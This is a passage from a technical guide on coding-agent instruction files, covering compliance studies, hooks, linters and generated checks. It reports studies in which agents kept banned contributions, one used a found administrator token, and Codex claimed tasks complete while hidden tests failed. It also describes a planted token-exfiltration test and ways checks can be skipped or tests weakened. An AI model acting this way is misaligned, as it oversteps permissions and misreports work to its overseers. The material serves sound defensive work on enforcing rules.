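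Khatri examined four of the failures that came closest to passing and found mistakes in design or logic that no fact in AGENTS.md would have prevented. A rule to use a particular package manager may work perfectly and still not change the score on a benchmark that checks only whether the code runs.

A team with a well-documented project has little reason to commit a generated file unedited. It should write down what the agent can't easily find out, such as an unusual convention or a slow test suite. The experiments favour leaving out directory layouts and architecture overviews, but Anthropic's advice is inconsistent. *Steering Claude Code* recommends putting the directory layout in CLAUDE.md, while Claude Code's `/doctor` command proposes cutting both because the agent can work them out from the code.

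### What each added line costs

The harness sends the root file with every request, so a 20-token line adds 1,000 input tokens to a 50-request session. Most of these are cheap because vendors cache the unchanged start of a conversation and charge less to reuse it. In Lulla and colleagues' runs without AGENTS.md, about 93% of input tokens came from the cache. The whole file also takes up little of the context window. In an illustrative session from Anthropic, a root CLAUDE.md uses 1,800 tokens, less than 1% of a 200,000-token window.

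The work that an instruction causes can cost much more than including the instruction in the file. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from generated files, the average cost of a task with GPT-5.2 on their new benchmark fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. They found no clear relationship between a file's length and its cost. A short instruction to run every test after every edit could therefore cost more than a page of description.

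Like Osmani, Anthropic warns that adding lines to a file makes the agent less likely to follow the others, and it recommends fewer than 200 lines per file. However, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no detectable difference between files of 25 and 500 lines in how often Claude Code added a required comment to each function. That instruction was very simple, so the result may not extend to rules that need judgement. The 200-line limit is a sensible convention, but there is no good evidence that adherence drops at that point.

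Finally, each new line can conflict with an existing one. Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, including between a developer's personal rules and the project's. McMillan found no detectable effect from a contradictory instruction in a second file, but tested only one such pair. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the file. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, and one more rule adds 50. Some pairs conflict only in particular situations. "Run the full test suite before committing" and "keep each session under ten minutes" are compatible until the suite takes longer than ten minutes.

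## Measuring whether agents follow written rules

Most experiments on instruction files have measured whether agents finish their tasks. This doesn't show whether they follow written rules, because an agent can pass every test while ignoring a project's naming rules. Researchers measure rule-following with the compliance rate, which is the proportion of applicable cases in which an agent followed a rule.

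### Compliance in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories. The study linked each version to the commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made while that version was in force, covering 6,541 commits in total.

A language model extracted candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept an instruction only if the file stated it explicitly, it described a concrete action, and following it would leave evidence in the changed files. "Run the linter" fails the last condition because the changed files do not show whether the agent ran it.

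A second model then tried to turn each remaining instruction into a script that could judge a commit. It wrote ten versions of the script and ten pairs of invented commits, each with one commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another version agreed with it on at least 60% of those pairs. (ContextCov, a tool for enforcing instruction files, also generates checks from them.)

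Finally, they ran each script only on commits that changed a relevant type of file. Without this filter, a rule about naming Python functions would count as followed whenever an agent edited only a settings file.

| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates in the 621 versions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Describe a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Leave evidence in the changed files | 6,552 |
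| Have an accepted script | 4,123 |
| Apply to at least one commit | 2,053 |

The average compliance rate across the 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few were close to it. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in only some. A team that checks a few rules and finds that agents obeyed them all therefore learns little about the others.

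Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and 26.3% applied to just one, where the rate can only be 0% or 100%. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five applicable commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. If agents had a 60% chance of following each instruction on each commit, at most about 9% of those instructions would be expected to be at an extreme (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.088).

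Faulty scripts could also produce such a split. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and judged that only 67 (71.3%) implemented their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a script can fail every commit, even when the agent follows the instruction. Other scripts reported compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation, so they could pass every commit. The scripts also checked whole files rather than the lines an agent had changed, so an old violation in a frequently edited file could count against the agent repeatedly.

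These errors push the average in opposite directions. Voria and colleagues sometimes call their non-compliance figure a minimum, but they acknowledge that overly strict scripts inflate it and that they can't calculate the net effect. The 59.8% is best read as a rough estimate for rules that a script can check in a commit. It is weak evidence about security rules, which made up only 18 of the 2,053 instructions.

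Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and Copilot's commits complied more often than Claude Code's (66.0% against 52.2%). Both differences remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. The difference between Copilot and Claude Code may not reflect the agents themselves, because their instruction files contained different kinds of instructions.

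Like Cai and colleagues, Voria and colleagues did not test agents without the instruction file for comparison, so an agent that ignored the file but copied the naming style of the surrounding code would still get full marks.

### Rules that the agent never opens

An agent may also break a rule because it has not read the rule. Many open-source projects keep their rules on AI contributions in a contributing guide or a policy file, which the harness does not load automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents look for these rules. They asked four combinations of agent and model to fix 106 issues in 49 repositories and recorded which files each agent opened.

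Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 runs in which the harness had not already loaded the rule. These runs produced 248 violations, and in 242 of them the agent never opened the file. A coding agent is therefore unlikely to read a rule that exists only in a contributing guide.

Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. In some runs, they added a sentence to AGENTS.md reminding agents to comply with the project's AI contribution policy. In others, they quoted the rule there. When an agent broke a rule in a run with neither addition, they sent it a message naming the clause and asking it to fix its submission. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents.

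| What the rule asks | No help | Reminder in AGENTS.md | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one feedback message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI truthfully | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute, because the project bans AI contributions | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Quoting the rule raised disclosure for three of the four agents but had almost no effect on the required checks. Feedback worked much better for both. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that reminders, quotations and feedback all raise compliance to at least 77%, but in their detailed results only feedback does so consistently. The feedback in their tests always named the right clause, whereas a real checker would sometimes be wrong.

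The required checks also show why a compliance rate needs a baseline. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran them in 92% of runs both without help and with the rule quoted. A team that measured only the runs with the rule quoted might credit AGENTS.md for something the agent was already doing.

Bans on AI contributions had almost no effect. With the ban quoted in AGENTS.md, three agents never refused and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. When GPT-5.5 was asked in the feedback message to withdraw its work, it kept the contribution in all 30 runs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept rules that add a step to their work but resist rules that would undo it. No agent unaided followed a fourth type of rule, which reserves a step for a person. This result fits the pattern, but each agent had only nine or ten valid runs.

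In the tests of bans, the user had asked for a fix and the repository prohibited one, so the agents faced conflicting instructions. The agents also prepared their contributions in a sandbox and never sent them to the real project, so in some cases a person might still have decided not to submit. Even so, projects probably can't rely on agents to obey a ban. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing bans outside the agent, for instance with a check that blocks the merge.

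Even agents that receive the rules break many of them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with repository policies, found that agents produced working patches in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs but followed only 51.8% to 63.8% of the policies that applied. In runs with a working patch, agents broke an average of 7.7 of about 22.6 policies. Giving agents the policies reduced the average to 6.6.

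### The layout of the file and the length of the session

McMillan's experiment, cited in the previous section for its findings on file length and contradictions, includes a baseline. Its instruction told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without an instruction file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance in the other sessions was a response to the instruction.

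McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, which produced 16,050 functions. The main comparisons used Sonnet 4.6 on one project and varied four features of the instruction files:

| Feature | Versions | Compliance, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
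| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two CLAUDE.md files in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory instruction in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. That can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data favoured "no effect" by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for the contradiction. They gave no such support for position or the number of files, where differences of less than about six percentage points remain possible.

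The task affected compliance more than the layout did. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Only one task consisted mainly of changing existing code, so the experiment can't show whether such work generally lowers compliance.

Compliance also fell as the agent wrote more code in a session, with each additional function reducing the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. The odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so an agent that starts with an 80% chance of complying has odds of 4. The odds would fall to 4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25 after ten more functions, a 69% chance of complying, and to 1.26 after twenty, a 56% chance.

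That calculation assumes a steady decline, but compliance did not fall steadily within sessions. Among sessions with at least one omission, the median first omission came at the fourth function. The agent still complied 55.0% of the time after its first omission, so it had not simply lost the instruction. The trend also varied by task. Each extra function lowered the odds of compliance by about 17% on the analytics page and 4.5% on the sidebar, while a third task showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while examining the data, and part of it may arise because agents write different kinds of function early and late in a session. The pattern needs independent replication.

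An agent can follow a rule in most functions and still break it at least once in most sessions. McMillan reports that 756 of 1,150 sessions with the instruction contained at least one omission. Two of the five tasks required only about one function each, and their compliance rates imply that they accounted for at most 82 of the 756. So at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three longer tasks (98%) included an omission, even though agents complied in roughly 60% of individual functions. The share of sessions without a violation is the relevant figure for a rule that must hold every time, though results for other rules may be quite different.

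These rates can't be assumed to hold for other models, projects or session lengths. With the same file, compliance was 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Opus 4.6, which was then the more capable model. Sonnet 4.6's compliance dropped to 56.7% on the second, larger project. Each session consisted of a single request, so the experiment doesn't cover long conversations in which the harness compacts the context.

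### When following a rule causes the failure

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found a case in which following a rule closely made the work worse. Dhuri preregistered the study, depositing the hypotheses and analysis code before running it. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each worked on small web applications under three conditions: no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, and a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri scored the results with tests that the agents could not see.

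Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points between no file and the rules file.

The drop came from one line in the rules file about idempotency. A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, so a customer whose payment is sent twice pays only once. Under the rule, any function handling a request that could be retried, such as a webhook or payment call, had to require an idempotency key, which is a unique label the caller sends with the request. Codex also required the key for requests that the tasks had not mentioned, such as one that issued access keys. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the application rejected their requests.

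On these tasks, the idempotency line conflicted with the file's instruction to implement exactly what each task asked, which Dhuri had not planned. Codex followed the idempotency line. Dhuri accepts that its reading was defensible, partly because the file's instructions also included choosing the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement that was consistent with the task. A compliance check for idempotency keys would have given Codex a high score and the agents that passed the hidden tests a lower one.

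Codex's own tests passed despite the problem, because Codex had written them to match its reading of the rule. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. These 11 steps came from only four applications, since each had three successive steps and later ones inherited the earlier mistake.

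The study could not show whether the rules file had a benefit to weigh against this loss, because there were no real bugs of the chosen kinds in any condition for the file to prevent. Dhuri's checkers flagged 31 possible bugs across all conditions, and all 31 were false alarms.

Dhuri's design has other weaknesses. One person wrote the rules, tasks and hidden tests and judged the results alone. Each combination of agent, application and condition ran only once, apart from a few repeats with Claude Code, so a new run might not reproduce Codex's interpretation. Codex also ran by mistake on its default model, gpt-6.1-sol, instead of the one Dhuri had registered.

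### Attempts to cross a boundary

Dhuri also tested whether agents would cross four security boundaries. In the first test, a service refused a request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have completed the job. In the second, an access token had expired or belonged to the wrong environment, but a more powerful one was in the repository near the description of a destructive command. The third included a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address, and the fourth included a recommendation for an invented software package. Dhuri ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with all permission prompts turned off, so the results don't show what those prompts would have stopped.

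For the first three boundaries, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a hard block that refused and logged any request on a fixed list. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, 3 without a file and 2 with the rules file. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, one with an administrator's token it had found in a backup file.

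Dhuri's experiment lacks the comparison needed to measure the effect of the rules file. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but because of a script error they ran only with it. In the neutral-file condition, which ran only without the gate, a forbidden request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused the requests in three of those. Since the gate stopped every listed request, the absence of crossings in the other two conditions does not show whether the rules file would have prevented them on its own.

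The attempts are also too few to show what effect the rules file had. Three attempts in 45 steps give a 95% interval of about 2% to 18%, and two in 45 give about 1% to 15%. These ranges overlap so much that the file could have helped, made no difference or done harm. Dhuri's analysis plan required at least 20 runs per condition at each boundary before drawing a conclusion, and the study had only 15.

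One result does suggest that a written rule changed behaviour. The rules file for the token test forbade agents to use credentials they had not been given for the task. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used the powerful token it found. In the five runs with the file, the found token never reached the service, although the blocked attempt with the administrator's token happened in one of them. The rule may have made misuse rarer, but it didn't eliminate it. The gate stopped the remaining attempt because Dhuri had listed that route in advance, and it would not have stopped an attempt through an unlisted route.

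### Measuring a team's own rule

How well an agent follows a rule varies with the rule, task, model and project, so a team that needs to know has to measure it. For example, a team might measure how well its agent follows the rule from the previous section that tells it to run the relevant test file with `pytest` before committing.

First, the rule must leave evidence of whether the agent followed it. The harness's log of tool calls shows whether the agent ran a test, but a commit does not, so a team with session logs can measure rules that Voria and colleagues had to exclude. A rule such as "Write readable code" is a poor first choice because a person or another model would have to judge each case.

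Next, the team writes a check that reads the log and marks the rule as followed, broken or not applicable. In this example, the rule applies if the agent changed the behaviour of code in `src/` and then made a commit. The agent followed it if it ran `pytest` on the relevant test file between its last edit and the commit. A script can find the edits and commands, but a person may need to decide whether an edit changed behaviour or only corrected a comment. The team should also decide how to count borderline cases before seeing any results. Yang and colleagues, for instance, counted a required check as run even if it failed.

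The check needs testing too. The team can write short sample logs for each of the three answers and confirm that the check classifies them correctly, then review some of its results from real sessions. Records of actions are more reliable than the agent's messages. Dhuri's automatic text search initially found only 7 of the 28 messages in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action. In Yang and colleagues' runs, some agents disclosed their use of AI but named the wrong company. A check that only looked for a disclosure would have missed that error.

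The sessions should use a disposable copy of the project, reset each time, and tasks similar to the team's normal work in kind and length. A test with one small function would miss most of the omissions that McMillan observed. Half the sessions should run without the rule, as a baseline. The team should alternate the two conditions, so that a change in the vendor's service affects both equally, and specify the model and harness version. McMillan used 50 sessions for each condition, spread over five tasks. In Dhuri's study, a three-step task with Claude Code cost about $0.78, so 100 such sessions would cost about $78.

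If a session contains many opportunities to break the rule, the team should still count sessions. Ten sessions with 20 functions each provide 200 observations, but a misunderstanding early in one session can affect all 20 of its functions. Treating the observations as independent would make the result look more precise than it is. The simplest solution is to record whether the agent followed the rule throughout each session.

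The last step is to calculate an interval. McMillan and Dhuri both use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the agent followed the rule in a share *p* of *n* sessions, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Suppose the agent ran the right test in 41 of 50 applicable sessions with the rule and 18 of 50 without it:

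| Condition | Sessions that followed the rule | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| Without the rule | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |

The rule raised compliance by 46 percentage points, with an interval of about 27 to 60 points (Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals). The rule clearly has an effect, but the agent might still break it in as many as three sessions out of ten. The method treats the sessions as independent, so if they cover only a few tasks, the interval is too narrow for predictions about other kinds of work.

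A perfect score needs a confidence interval too, because a failure that does not recur in ten runs may still be fairly common. Yang and colleagues point out that zero cases in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%, so a team would need many more trials before removing a safeguard based on such a result.

The team should report the counts and intervals with the date, the model and harness versions, the tasks and the exact wording of the rule. It should also report how many tasks the agent completed correctly in each condition, since a rule can have its intended effect and still break the product, as the idempotency rule did for Codex.

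## Automating a rule with hooks, linters and build checks

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents were far more likely to disclose their use of AI or run the required checks after a message naming the rule they had broken than with a reminder in AGENTS.md. An automated check can send such a message whenever it finds a violation, so nobody has to watch the session.

### How a hook works

Suppose a team wants to stop its agent from committing disabled tests. In Claude Code, the team could register a hook with this entry in `.claude/settings.json`:

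```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Bash",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "if": "Bash(git commit *)",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/scripts/check-skips.sh",
            "args": []
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The hook runs on the `PreToolUse` event, which comes after the model produces a tool call and before the harness carries it out. The matcher limits the hook to the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and the `if` line limits it further to commands that make a commit. The last two lines name the program and tell Claude Code to start it directly instead of through a shell.

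If the model requests `git add -A && git commit -m "Fix checkout"`, Claude Code checks each part of the command, finds the commit and starts the script. It passes the script a description of the call in JSON, a standard text format for data. Shortened, the description looks like this:

```json
{
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "cwd": "/home/dev/shop",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
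    "command": "git add -A && git commit -m \"Fix checkout\""
  }
}
```

The script replies with its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation gives these effects for a script that prints no JSON of its own:

| Exit code | What Claude Code does | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continues with its normal permission checks | The command's usual result |
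| 2 | Refuses the call | The script's error message, in place of the result |
| Any other | Shows the developer an error notice and continues | The command's usual result |

The last row is easy to get wrong because Unix programs conventionally return 1 when they fail. A script that finds a violation and exits with 1 doesn't stop anything.

A script can also exit with 0 and print a JSON decision that allows the call, denies it, changes the command or sends it to a person for approval. When several hooks match one call, Claude Code runs them in parallel, and a single denial overrides any approvals. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a denial holds even when the developer has turned off permission prompts. However, Anthropic describes the `if` filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system, which includes deny rules, for anything that must never run.

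Claude Code hooks can also use a language model to make the check. This suits rules that need judgement, but the model may not give the same answer each time, which brings back some of the uncertainty of written guidance.

### Hook events in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has more than 30 hook events. Codex had eleven in version 0.148.0, released in August 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). Version 0.150.0, released nine days later, added one for interruptions (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*). Codex took its event names from Claude Code, but events with the same name can behave differently in the two tools. The Codex column below follows OpenAI's *Hooks* as of May 2026, so a team should check it against the current version.

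| Event | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| `UserPromptSubmit`: a person sends a request | Can block the request or add context | The same |
| `PreToolUse`: before a tool call | Can allow, deny or rewrite the call, or ask a person | Can deny or rewrite the call, but can't ask a person |
| `PostToolUse`: after a tool call | Runs only if the call succeeded; `PostToolUseFailure` covers the rest | Also runs after shell commands that fail |
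| `PreCompact`: before compaction | Can add instructions for the summary | Can stop the compaction |
| `Stop`: the agent is about to finish | Can make the agent continue | The same |

The second row matters most to a team that copies its hooks from one tool to the other. If a `PreToolUse` hook returns "ask", Claude Code normally shows the developer a prompt, but Codex reports that as an error and runs the command.

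Codex also requires each developer to review and trust a hook before it runs, unless their organisation imposes the hook. This protects people who download a repository containing a malicious hook. But the trust applies only to the exact definition they reviewed, so when a colleague changes the hook's settings, Codex skips the hook for each developer until they approve the new version. OpenAI warns that `PreToolUse` catches only simple shell calls and that an agent can often do the same work through another tool.

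Other products use different names for the same idea. Cursor calls the event before a shell command `beforeShellExecution`, according to Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide that shows three versions of one hook.

### When each check runs and who can skip it

A hook is part of the harness, so it doesn't affect a person typing in a separate terminal or a colleague's agent from another vendor. Checks attached to git or the build server cover more people but run later.

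| Check | When it runs | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | Whenever someone or something starts it | The agent, by not running it or by adding a comment that silences the warning |
| Agent hook | At its event in the loop | A developer who turns hooks off, and anyone working outside that harness |
| Commit check | When git records a change | Anyone who adds `--no-verify` to the command, or who never installed the check |
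| Merge check | On the build server, before a change joins the shared code | People with permission to override the repository's rules |

Running a linter after each edit makes errors easier to fix, because the agent still has the surrounding code in its context. In Claude Code, a hook on the Edit and Write tools can do this, but it doesn't run when a shell command rewrites the same file. The `FileChanged` event fires however the file is changed, but only afterwards, so it can't prevent the change.

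Git doesn't copy its commit hooks when someone clones a repository, so each developer has to install them. An agent can also skip them with `--no-verify`. A hook in the agent's harness avoids both problems for that agent. Vaughan (2026) describes one for Codex that runs the tests before each `git commit` and returns any failures to the agent.

The merge check is the only one of the four that a team can require for every change, whoever wrote it. But if the build server runs the proposed change's copy of the check script, an agent can weaken the script and break the rule in the same submission. Running the copy from the main branch prevents this.

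### A check for disabled tests

Osmani's script for catching disabled JavaScript tests searches for `.skip(` and `xit(`. The second string also occurs inside `process.exit(1)`, a routine way to end a program. The version below avoids that mistake and looks for commented-out tests too:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# scripts/check-skips.sh [what git should compare]
changes=$(git diff -U0 "${1:-HEAD}" -- ':/*.test.js') || exit 2

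found=$(grep '^+' <<< "$changes" |
        grep -E '\.skip\(|[^a-z]xit\(|// *(it|test)\(')

if [ -n "$found" ]; then
  cat >&2 <<EOF
This change adds lines that appear to disable a test:
$found
Restore the test and correct the code it covers, then commit again.
If the test itself is wrong, leave it enabled and tell the user why.
If these lines disable no test, ask the user to make the commit.
EOF
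  exit 2
fi
```

The first command lists the lines in `.test.js` files that differ from the last commit. The next keeps the added lines and searches them for the three patterns. If it finds any, the script prints the message and exits with code 2.

It should stop this change, in which an agent turns off a failing test instead of repairing the payment code:

```diff
- it('refuses an expired card', async () => {
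+ it.skip('refuses an expired card', async () => {
```

It also stops this one, which is perfectly acceptable:

```diff
+ const page = await orders.find().skip(20).limit(10).toArray();
```

Here, a new test for a page of results contains a database query that uses `.skip(20)` to leave out the first 20 orders. The team could narrow the pattern to `(it|test|describe)\.skip\(`, which would allow the query. But the check would then miss `suite.skip(`, which disables a whole group of tests in some projects.

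The message allows for this kind of mistake. Its first two lines show the agent what the script matched, and the third gives the repair. The last two give the agent an honest alternative when the repair would be wrong, because without one it may rewrite good code until the check passes. Lopopolo's team wrote its linter messages on the same principle.

How a hook delivers its message matters as much as the wording. In Claude Code, an error message does not reach the model if the hook exits with 0. A hook can also add context without blocking anything. Anthropic recommends writing this context as plain facts, such as "This repo uses `bun test`", because text that resembles a command from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against planted instructions.

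The same script works in three places. The agent hook runs it without an argument to compare the working files with the last commit. The hook can't rely on staged changes, because agents often stage and commit in one command and the hook runs before either step. The comparison misses test files that git isn't tracking yet. A git commit hook can run `check-skips.sh --cached` to check exactly what git is about to record, including new files. The build server can run the script with `origin/main...HEAD` to check everything a proposed change would add.

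### How checks go wrong, and how to test them

A check fails open if it lets an action through when the check itself breaks. Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default, so the tool call continues if the script is missing, crashes or prints invalid JSON. Since version 2.1.295, developers can add `"onFailure": "block"` to a hook to make it fail closed.

Even this setting can't catch a script that breaks but still exits with 0. For example, Anthropic's sample hook for blocking `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders, uses a separate program called `jq` to extract the command from the JSON. If `jq` isn't installed, the script searches an empty string, finds nothing and exits with 0. Anthropic tells readers to install `jq`, but a new laptop or build machine may not have it. To test for both problems, a team can rename the script and ask the agent to run a harmless command that the hook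 covers, then restore the script and repeat the test with `jq` unavailable. If the hook is meant to fail closed, Claude Code should block the command both times.

If a hook fails closed, a typing error in its script can stop every commit the agent attempts. The hook for disabled tests can reasonably fail open, because the merge check runs the same script later. The merge check must fail closed, so the script needs `|| exit 2` after the git command. Running `check-skips.sh no-such-commit` should then print an error from git and return 2. A hook that protects files outside the repository should also fail closed, because no later check covers those files.

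Wrong paths and matchers can also disable checks with little warning. A mistyped script path produces only a brief notice. The matcher `mcp__memory` matches no tools; `mcp__memory__.*` covers every tool from a server called "memory". On Windows without Git Bash, Claude Code has no Bash tool, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. In the script above, the `:/` before the file pattern makes git search from the top of the repository. Without it, the script would ignore the rest of the project whenever the agent was working in a subfolder. A team can check for these problems by disabling a test on purpose and asking the agent to commit the change, once from the top folder, once from a subfolder and once on each operating system the team uses. Claude Code's `/hooks` command lists the hooks it has loaded, but only an attempt like this shows that they match.

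Slow checks waste time and may let an action through if they time out. Claude Code and Codex both give most hooks ten minutes by default. When a `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code runs out of time, the tool call goes ahead. A commit hook that ran opshin's full test suite, which takes more than 20 minutes, would delay each commit by ten minutes and then let it through untested. Both tools can run a hook in the background (Codex since version 0.148.0), but a background hook can't block the action. A team should time the script on its largest recent change, then add a pause longer than the time limit and check whether the agent's commit still succeeds.

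False blocks are easy to write by accident. Anthropic's example script for protecting files refuses edits to any path that contains `.env`, the usual name for a file of passwords. It therefore also refuses `.env.example`, a template that projects share on purpose. A team can estimate how often its own check will do this by running it on changes that people have already accepted:

```bash
for c in $(git rev-list --no-merges -n 200 main); do
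  scripts/check-skips.sh "$c^..$c" 2>/dev/null || echo "$c"
done
```

This prints each of the last 200 commits that the script would have stopped. Someone then has to read them, since a few may be real violations that reviewers missed. Even if none of the 200 is a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%, and it could differ for agents, which may write code unlike the project's past commits.

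An agent can also pass a check without following the rule's purpose. Told not to skip a failing test, it can delete the test, empty it, or replace its condition with one that is always true. A script that looks only for skipped tests would accept all three. To see whether this happens, a team can put a bug into a disposable copy of the project, ask the agent to make the tests pass, and repeat the session several times. After each session, the team can compare the number of tests that ran before and after, then put the bug back into the agent's version. If every test still passes, the agent changed the tests instead of fixing the code. The team can also add a permanent merge check that requires a person's approval whenever fewer tests run than on the main branch.

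### Generating checks from an instruction file

Writing and testing a check by hand takes long enough that most lines in an instruction file will never get one. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that generates them. It first splits the file into separate instructions, keeping the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" means something narrower than it does alone, so a language model rewrites it as a complete rule about backend tests. The model then assigns each rule to one of four types and writes a check for it:

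- Source checks parse the code and search its structure, for example for a forbidden function.
- Command checks stand in for programs such as `npm`. When the agent types `npm`, the shell finds ContextCov's substitute first, which examines the command and either refuses it or passes it to the real program. An agent that gives the real program's full path avoids the substitute.
- Structural architecture checks examine folder locations and a map of which parts of the code depend on which others.
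- Semantic architecture checks cover principles that only a reader could judge. A language model compares the code with the rule and can issue a warning but not a block.

ContextCov stores the results in a file that developers can read and edit before using them. Once the checks exist, only the semantic ones need a language model. When ContextCov refuses an action, it names the broken rule and suggests an alternative, such as looking at the build task's output instead of running `npm run compile`.

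Sharma first applied ContextCov to 723 popular repositories and ran the resulting checks on their existing code:

| Type of check | Checks generated | Checks that reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 13,183 | 32% |
| Command | 12,080 | 31% |
| Architecture, structural | 9,111 | 29% |
| Architecture, semantic | 11,942 | 3% |
| All | 46,316 | 24% |

These figures don't show how often agents break rules. Sharma couldn't tell which code came from agents, and a report might point to a real violation, an outdated instruction or a faulty check. The figure for commands is especially hard to interpret, because those checks examine commands as they run, and no commands run in a stored repository. Sharma also reports that 99.997% of the generated programs were valid Python, but a valid program can still test for the wrong thing.

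A later version of the paper tested agents directly on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using 788 checks for its 12 repositories. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov, 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work for compliance.

The comparison is biased towards ContextCov because its own checks were used for scoring. Agents in the first group had received reports from those checks and could correct their work, while the other agents' work was checked only at the end. The result is good evidence that agents fix the problems that checks report, but weaker evidence that the code came closer to what maintainers wanted, particularly because the instruction files for the test were machine-generated.

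Whether such checks should block work depends on how often they are wrong. In a sample of 384 reported violations, 82.81% were genuine (95% interval roughly 79% to 86%), so about one in six was false. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reports, and Sharma compared its judgements with a person's on the same sample. If an agent triggers five reports in a session and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.828⁵, or about 61%. Errors probably cluster, since one faulty check can produce many false reports, so some projects would see far fewer false reports and others far more. The scripts generated in Voria and colleagues' work were also often based on a misreading of their instructions.

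Sharma accepts false blocks in exchange for strictness. ContextCov treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on three rival package managers throughout the repository, even if whoever wrote the rule meant only one folder. Sharma calls this "fail-closed", though the problem is an ambiguous rule, not a broken check. Sharma argues that a developer can correct a false block by making the instruction more precise, whereas a missed violation stays in the code and later agents copy it. The agent might also propose the correction.

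That reasoning holds while a developer is available. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, and if it is also allowed to edit the instruction file, it can remove the rule that stopped it. An error rate of one in six is tolerable for a warning, which sends the agent through another round of the loop, but too high for a block that nobody has reviewed. A team could use ContextCov to draft its checks, run them as warnings, and delete those that misfire on past commits. It would then turn a warning into a block only after someone has read the check and tried it on a change it should stop and one it should allow.

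## Blocking actions with deny rules, sandboxes and managed settings

A team can block some actions without writing a program. Coding agents come with permission rules, which are lines in a settings file that the harness compares with each tool call before running it. Operating systems, databases and code-hosting services can also refuse actions, and their limits still apply when a permission rule misses something.

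### How a harness decides a tool call

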